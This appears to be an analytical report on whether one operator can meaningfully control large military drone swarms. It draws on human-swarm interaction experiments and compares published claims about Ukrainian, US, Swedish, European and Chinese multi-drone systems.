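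Results from other tasks conflict. Roundtree and colleagues review experiments in which group displays did worse than displays of individual robots when people had to steer a swarm towards some places and away from others. Group displays did as well or better when people had to recognise the swarm's overall structure, or when the radio link's capacity varied. Many tasks need information about both individual robots and the whole swarm. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator has to know to find a target with a swarm in a changing environment, including the positions of the active robots, how many are near the target, and where most of them are.

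### Reaching one drone through a group command

Seeing an individual drone is of little use if the operator cannot command it. In Roundtree and colleagues' experiment, even people who could see every drone could not command one individually. They could order a group to investigate a site further, which sent ten more of its uncommitted drones there, but they could not choose which ten. Drones received the order only at their group's base, so a drone that was away exploring could not respond until it returned.

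In a system designed by Divband Soorati and colleagues, the operator controls a swarm by marking areas on a map. Drones within radio range pick up the new map and pass it on when they meet others. In simulations with 15 drones, an order took 100 to 200 of the 1,000 time steps to have a significant effect on the whole swarm. When the operator marked a no-fly zone, drones that had not yet received the order flew straight across it.

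This loss of control over individual drones did not measurably harm the swarm's performance on its shared task. Fifteen computer scientists used the system to track a moving disaster, sometimes by marking areas and sometimes by sending individual drones to targets. The swarm's map was almost equally accurate with both methods, and more accurate than when the swarm worked alone. Divband Soorati and colleagues argue that picking individual drones takes much more mental effort, but they give no workload scores for the two methods.

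Some systems let the operator direct a few vehicles at a time. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes a tablet display that 31 people used to guide a simulated swarm past hazards. The display shows trapped robots in yellow, and the user frees one by swiping near it. But the swipe pushes every robot within a certain distance, including those that were working normally.

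Mixed-granularity control lets the operator command the task, a group or a single robot, as needed. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) reports a test in which 14 pairs of students used eight real robots to push two objects into place. In one condition, both people could use every kind of command. In the other, one person could only mark where an object should go, and the robots organised the pushing themselves. The partner could only move robots to position the objects precisely.

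| System | Can the operator see one vehicle? | Can the operator move one vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Roundtree and colleagues, group icons | No | No |
| Roundtree and colleagues, individual display | Yes | No, orders go to the group |
| Divband Soorati and colleagues, marked areas | Only as part of a heat map | Only by changing a map that the drones share |
| *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* | Yes | Yes, but the swipe also moves its neighbours |
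| Patel and Pinciroli, mixed control | Yes | Yes, but the rest of its team pauses |

The pause in the last row is a directability problem that grows with the size of the group. If drone 31 belonged to a team of 50 that worked this way, a 30-second correction would take almost 25 minutes of combined flying time from the other 49 drones.

### When a commander does not need to see every drone

An operator who treats the swarm as one unit may miss faults in single drones, because a drone can report only the faults its software detects. Military commanders have always directed units without watching each member, and they would do worse if they tried, but soldiers can notice and report their own mistakes and are accountable for what they do. Whether the operator can ignore single drones therefore depends on how much harm an undetected fault could do.

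An experiment by Goodrich and colleagues suggests that extra detail can make planning harder. They had 30 people plan missions in which three robots crossed dangerous ground and reached three targets at the same time or in a set order. One display showed the robots' paths on a map. The others showed only the possible arrival times, the risk to each robot, or a graph of risk against arrival time. People found the map significantly harder to use, and with it they chose plans that exposed the robots to more risk. The map helped only when some areas were off limits, by letting people decide faster.

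Information that seems essential can therefore distract operators, at least while they are choosing a plan. The software had already ensured that the robots would arrive on time, so people who adjusted individual paths were mostly interfering. But participants in this task did not have to watch for a robot that departed from its plan. The stuck-robot experiment in the same paper tested that, and people needed an alert.

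A swarm can also succeed despite losing many of its members. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated 100 robots that searched for the best new base without human help. In one environment, traps caught an average of 39.7% of the robots, but all the others settled on the best site. An operator who tried to rescue every trapped robot would have had about 40 to attend to, even though the mission was going well.

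In two of the ten environments, though, about 70% of the robots chose a worse site that was closer to their starting point. An operator who knew about the better site could have corrected this with a group command, without tracking individual robots. Crandall and colleagues also warn that an operator with too much control becomes a single point of failure, because one mistaken order can mislead every robot. They propose that the swarm weigh the operator's input alongside its other information. They hypothesize that greater human influence makes a swarm less tolerant of faults, but they only sketch possible curves for this relationship and don't measure it.

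Ignoring individual drones works best when another drone can take over the job, the fault does no harm elsewhere, and the group display shows the missing work. In a search for a missing pilot, 50 drones might each cover one strip. If drone 31 crashes in an empty field, the map shows an unsearched strip and another drone can cover it. If drone 31 flies over the wrong ground and reports its strip as searched, another drone could still cover the strip, but the map shows no gap. The false report is much more dangerous because nobody will look there again, and the pilot has a 2% chance of being in that strip if all 50 are equally likely.

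Treating the swarm as one unit also works only if faults are independent of each other. If a jammer has pulled drone 31 off course, the drones behind it may follow. An operator who sees only the swarm's average position misses the earliest warning, which is the first drone going off course. By the time the average has moved far enough to notice, much of the swarm may be affected.

### Why low workload does not show that a person is in control

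If drone 31 is armed and attacks the village by mistake, that is a failure even if the other 49 drones do their jobs perfectly. The operator also lacks meaningful human control over drone 31, because they cannot see it to understand what it is doing or reach it to influence it. Approving the group as a whole, as in the earlier example of the ambulance among 20 marked vehicles, does not provide that understanding or influence.

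Meanwhile, the operator may feel comfortable. An operator with a workload of 40 out of 100 may be checking the right drones with time to spare, or may have stopped checking, so the workload estimates from Fort Campbell cannot show whether either operator there would have noticed a drone like number 31.

Patel and Pinciroli's experiment offers direct evidence that low workload can go with low involvement. Their rankings imply that 13 of the 14 people who had only object-level commands in the restricted condition found the mixed condition more mentally demanding. In the restricted condition, these people also used their screens much less than their partners did. Patel and Pinciroli conclude that these people were "out of the loop", meaning less engaged in the task and less aware of its state.

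The evidence on engagement is stronger than the evidence on awareness. Twelve of the 14 participants reported that mixed control took more concentration, but only nine reported gaining more information from it, and nine felt more familiar with the situation in the restricted condition. Participants did only the first half of the job in the restricted condition, so they may have been less involved because they had less to do. The study used eight robots and no weapons, so it shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it would be in a large armed swarm.

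Other results suggest that delegating more does not always mean knowing less. In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, people answered questions about what the groups were doing and what they would do next. When the groups relied on the operator to reach agreement, accuracy was 18% lower for questions about the future than about the present. When the groups used a decision method that let them agree on their own, the drop was less than 2%. A well-designed autonomous group can therefore be easier to predict than one that needs constant direction. However, these predictions were again about groups, and a person can correctly predict a group's choice even when one of its members is in the wrong place.

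Ahlskog (2024) found that a heatmap-guided display for search and rescue with several drones reduced mental load and increased trust. More trust is an improvement if the drones are reliable enough to justify it. But if the display also hides their faults, the operator will feel more confident and check them less often, and workload scores will improve because of the reduced checking.

In their paper on the escape-room simulations, Perkins and colleagues argue that a person in a human-machine team should own the mission's goals and help shape its strategy, not just hand out tasks or act as a help desk for stuck robots. An operator in a help-desk role can have a very low workload between calls. If the operator of an armed swarm has only that role, the software makes most of the decisions and the operator hears only about those it cannot make.

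A test of control must measure whether the operator can prevent a specific error. Suppose drone 31 leaves its strip and flies at 15 metres per second toward the edge of the area where the operator has authorised attacks, 300 metres away. It will cross that edge in 20 seconds. If the operator takes five seconds to notice an alert, eight to understand it and two to give an order, the order has five seconds to reach the drone. A direct radio link would probably be fast enough. An order that spreads from drone to drone might not be, and without an alert the operator would not have begun to react. The operator's workload could be the same in all three cases.

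An order to stop the whole swarm would remove the need to find and select drone 31, and it takes the same effort for 50 drones as for 500. The order would have to override the swarm's own decisions, so Crandall and colleagues' idea of treating human input as one more piece of information would be unsuitable here, even if it works well for choosing search areas. Stopping every drone also gives up the mission because of one drone, so the operator has a reason to hesitate. The operator still has to know that something is wrong, so a stop button restores much of the lost directability but not observability.

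Exercises could test this by making a few drones stray without warning the operator. Researchers could then record how many the operator noticed, how long each drone took to obey, and whether it would have attacked by then. Repeating the exercise with 20, 50 and 200 drones would show how quickly control over individual drones declines as the swarm grows, even if the operator's workload stays flat.

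## Do current military systems show one operator controlling hundreds of drones?

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show one operator controlling hundreds of drones. Ministers, manufacturers and state broadcasters have credited one person with controlling 96, 100 or more than 200 drones, but the groups reported in combat ranged from three to eight. Researchers have published far more about the 2021 Fort Campbell exercise than anyone has about the newer systems.

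### Ukraine's cargo drones

The multi-drone control that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence described in November 2026 is already in use at the front. The drones take off one after another and fly most of the way by themselves, without satellite navigation, but the operator flies each one by hand in the final minutes.

The ministry does not say how long this last step takes. If it takes two minutes, one operator can guide at most 30 drones an hour to their drop points, even if the battalion owns 300. If each drone flies out for 20 minutes, flies back for 20 and spends ten on the ground getting new cargo and a fresh battery, its cycle lasts 50 minutes, and 25 drones keep the operator fully busy. If the last step takes five minutes, the limit drops to ten drones and 12 deliveries an hour.

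Longer flights would raise the number of drones per operator without increasing deliveries. With 40 minutes of flying each way, the cycle lasts 90 minutes and one operator can handle 45 drones, but still only 30 deliveries an hour. Deliveries per operator would therefore be a better measure of this system than drones per operator.

The limit is lower if the drones arrive together. If ten reach the drop point at once, the last one waits 18 minutes, fully loaded and close to the enemy. Launching them two minutes apart avoids this, unless wind or a detour lets some catch up with others. The manual step is also when each drone most needs a good video link, and it comes at the end of the route, where jamming is probably strongest.

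Even so, the software can save a lot of work. An operator flying the whole outbound trip by hand could make at most three deliveries an hour, so the example allows a tenfold gain. The battalion's deliveries only doubled, perhaps because loading, batteries or the supply of drones limited them.

Russian developers have described a similar arrangement for attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Russian defence-industry source who told the state news agency TASS that one operator can run several first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera. The operator switches between them while the rest cruise to save battery. The source said Russian forces had tested this in combat. If the operator still steers each drone onto its target, attacks have to happen one at a time, as with the cargo deliveries.

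### Ukraine's small attack groups

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a night attack on a Russian position by three drones using software from the company Swarmer. The operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone scouts, finds the target and plots a route, and the others choose when to drop their bombs.

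Nobody has to steer the drones, so the operator's work depends mainly on the number of targets. Eight groups of three drones could require eight decisions about what to attack. Ukrainska Pravda does not report whether the operator gives the attack order before or after seeing the target. If the operator gives the order before seeing the target, they have approved a search area and a type of target, and the software decides which objects match.

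Ukraine's Arms Monitor relays an officer's account that his unit usually flies three drones with the software and that other units have flown up to eight. Swarmer has tested the software with as many as 25 drones and plans tests with more than 100. A standard mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and an operator), compared with nine without the software. That is still one person per drone with three drones, and fewer than three drones per person with eight. Even so, cutting the crew by two-thirds is a big saving for an army short of people.

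Sources disagree about how common swarm attacks are. Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainians had used the company's software in more than 70,000 operations. However, RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, states that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Both could be right, because the commentary refers to drones that react together to new situations, and the founder's total does not show how many operations involved a group of drones.

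Roman Kostenko, secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, has forecast a much larger number. He said that hundreds of drones under one operator could be patrolling the ground between the two armies in 2026, according to dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*. He was not describing a working system.

### The Pentagon's control software

On 19 November 2026, the US Department of War announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, its software for letting one operator direct a mixed fleet. Newsroom America's account doesn't give the number of vehicles. The department will not publish results until the contest to develop the software ends. Under rules the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) set in January, companies must complete each round of tests to continue, so some of the software has presumably passed at least one round.

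Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One is for craft 1 to 5 to form a diagonal line, and another is for the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. Plain language should make such orders quicker to give, but the operator still has to know which five vehicles to name and where to set the line.

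The guidance also requires the software to show when it has lost contact with vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control". This matters when counting drones per operator, because a drone that is out of contact may still be following its last order without being under anyone's control.

Swarm Forge, a US test in January 2026, used only four drones. One led the other three, which struck three mock tanks almost simultaneously. The contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that one person chose the targets and left the rest to the software. The drones timed their own attack, which is very hard to do by hand, but each attacking drone still had its own target. At that ratio, an operator who had to choose each target separately would make 100 choices for 100 attacking drones.

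Reports of larger US groups are harder to trace. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Vesti, retells a report from The Times of London. According to Karpenko, US contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100 vehicles, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500. Karpenko does not say how many people ran the demonstrated networks, so their fan-out cannot be calculated from the article.

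### Sweden and other European trials

In January 2025, Sweden's defence minister said that one soldier can control up to 100 small drones with software from the aerospace company Saab (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). The demonstration video shows ten drones (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*). A Saab spokesperson said that the operator can assign tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

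*Saab Unveils Secret Drone Swarming Capability For Swedish Military* (Osborne, 2025) reports that the drones divide tasks among themselves and can pass data back along a chain, and that Saab says soldiers can learn the system in days. When the minister gave the figure of 100, the army had yet to test the system in an exercise called Arctic Strike, planned for the following month.

The system is mainly used for reconnaissance, and the drones in the video send pictures to operators on the ground. One person with a phone could assign search areas to 100 drones but could not watch 100 video feeds. Software would have to pick out the important pictures, or other people would have to watch the feeds.

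In retelling The Times, Karpenko also claims that at least six European defence companies have successfully tested systems in which one person controls 18 drones at once. That number is believable, since it is not far above the 12 missiles per operator in the Navy simulation. But Karpenko does not name the companies or say what the operators had to do. Eighteen drones flying one search pattern would be much easier to supervise than 18 looking for separate targets.

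Reports on other European trials give even less detail about operators. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company Thales has begun flying its single-operator system, SwarmMaster. At a British demonstration that Janes attended, Applied Intuition UK described having one person supervise many drones as a goal, but its control centre held several operators directing one or more swarms.

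The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a 2026 trial near Copehill Down, England, where British, US and Australian forces took turns flying swarms. Two weeks of preparation preceded one week of missions. The trial mainly tested data sharing between the countries' systems, and the army does not say how many drones each operator controlled. The following year, it plans to add virtual drones to reach the size of swarm it might use in combat. Virtual drones made the operator's job easier at Fort Campbell, so the army will need to report them separately from real ones to show how many drones one person can handle.

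### Chinese reports of 96 and 200 drones

The largest claim comes from China's National University of Defence Technology, a military university. On 20 January 2026, state television reported on its swarm test. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) summarise the broadcast's claims in *PLA Watch*: one soldier could control more than 200 drones, while software assigns the tasks and switches drones between scouting, diversion and attack. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) also attributes the number to the Chinese military.

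Accounts differ on what the broadcast showed. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports that 200 fixed-wing drones took off together from several vehicles under one operator. It also describes footage of more than one researcher monitoring several drones on one screen. The footage doesn't show how much of the work one soldier did.

DroneXL points out that nobody could manage 200 flight paths if the automation failed. An operator who spent ten seconds on each drone would take about 33 minutes to reach the last one.

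A second Chinese system, Atlas, comes from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), one operator can control up to 96 Atlas drones, the load of two launch vehicles. The broadcaster's shot list includes a vehicle launching drones, an operator at work, a drone striking its target and, as the last item, an animation of a swarm. It does not give the number of drones flown.

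Each vehicle launches a drone every three seconds, so it can empty its 48 tubes in under two and a half minutes. With two vehicles launching at once, the operator would have a second and a half per drone, so the drones must already carry their instructions or receive them from software. An engineer in the footage says the swarm identified the command vehicle by itself from among three similar-looking targets, but it is unclear what the operator decided.

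Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, attributes the 96-drone figure to the manufacturer but finds it somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims. Those claims may also be exaggerated, so they are weak support. Hosford also quotes CETC's engineers as saying that the drones can complete a mission together with "zero signal". If that is true, the drones could finish a mission after the operator who launched them has lost the signal and can no longer control any of them.

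### What each system showed and what officials announced

The table separates numbers supported by footage or by accounts of tests and missions from numbers announced by officials and companies. "Not stated" means the information is not in the sources above.

| System | Shown or reported in use | Announced | Operator's part | Work done one drone or target at a time | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
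| Ukraine, multi-drone control | In use at the front, number not stated | No number | Marks an area, then flies each drone at the end | Final minutes of every flight | Not stated |
| Ukraine, Swarmer | 3 to 8 in combat, 25 in a test | Tests with more than 100 | Marks a search area and orders the attack | Possibly target approval | Planner and navigator |
| US, Swarm Forge | 4 | No larger number | Chooses targets | Possibly target choice | Not stated |
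| US, Orchestrator | No results yet | A mixed fleet, no number | States goals in plain language | Not stated | Not stated |
| US networks, secondhand | More than 100, number of operators not stated | Up to 500 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sweden, Saab | 10 in a video | Up to 100 | Assigns tasks to one or more swarms | Not stated | Not stated |
| Six European companies, secondhand | 18 | No larger number | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
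| China, Atlas | A launch and a strike, number not stated | Up to 96 | Unclear | Not stated | Separate command and support vehicles |
| China, defence university | Accounts differ on whether 200 flew | More than 200 | Unclear | Not stated | Several researchers at the screen |

### Support crews and missing operator data

Large swarms also need people to launch and maintain them. Gosselin-Malo notes that the small drones typical of swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes. To keep 100 in the air, a crew has to land one and launch another every 18 seconds. If changing a battery and relaunching takes two minutes, about seven people have to work constantly. Single-use attack drones don't need this turnaround, but someone still has to arm and load them.

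According to RUSI, each drone operator in Ukraine already depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering. If one operator takes over the work of ten, most of these jobs remain, and some grow with the number of drones. An army that plans its staffing only from the ratio of drones to operators would have far too few people.

None of the announcements in the table came with data on the operators, such as their workload, their mistakes or how long drones waited for them. RUSI's commentary says one person can reliably control 100 drones today, but it gives no such data either. The Orchestrator contest could provide some when the Pentagon publishes its results. In DIU's announcement, the general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group says the human must always clearly understand "what the system is doing and why". To test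 that, the evaluators would have to stop operators mid-mission and ask them.
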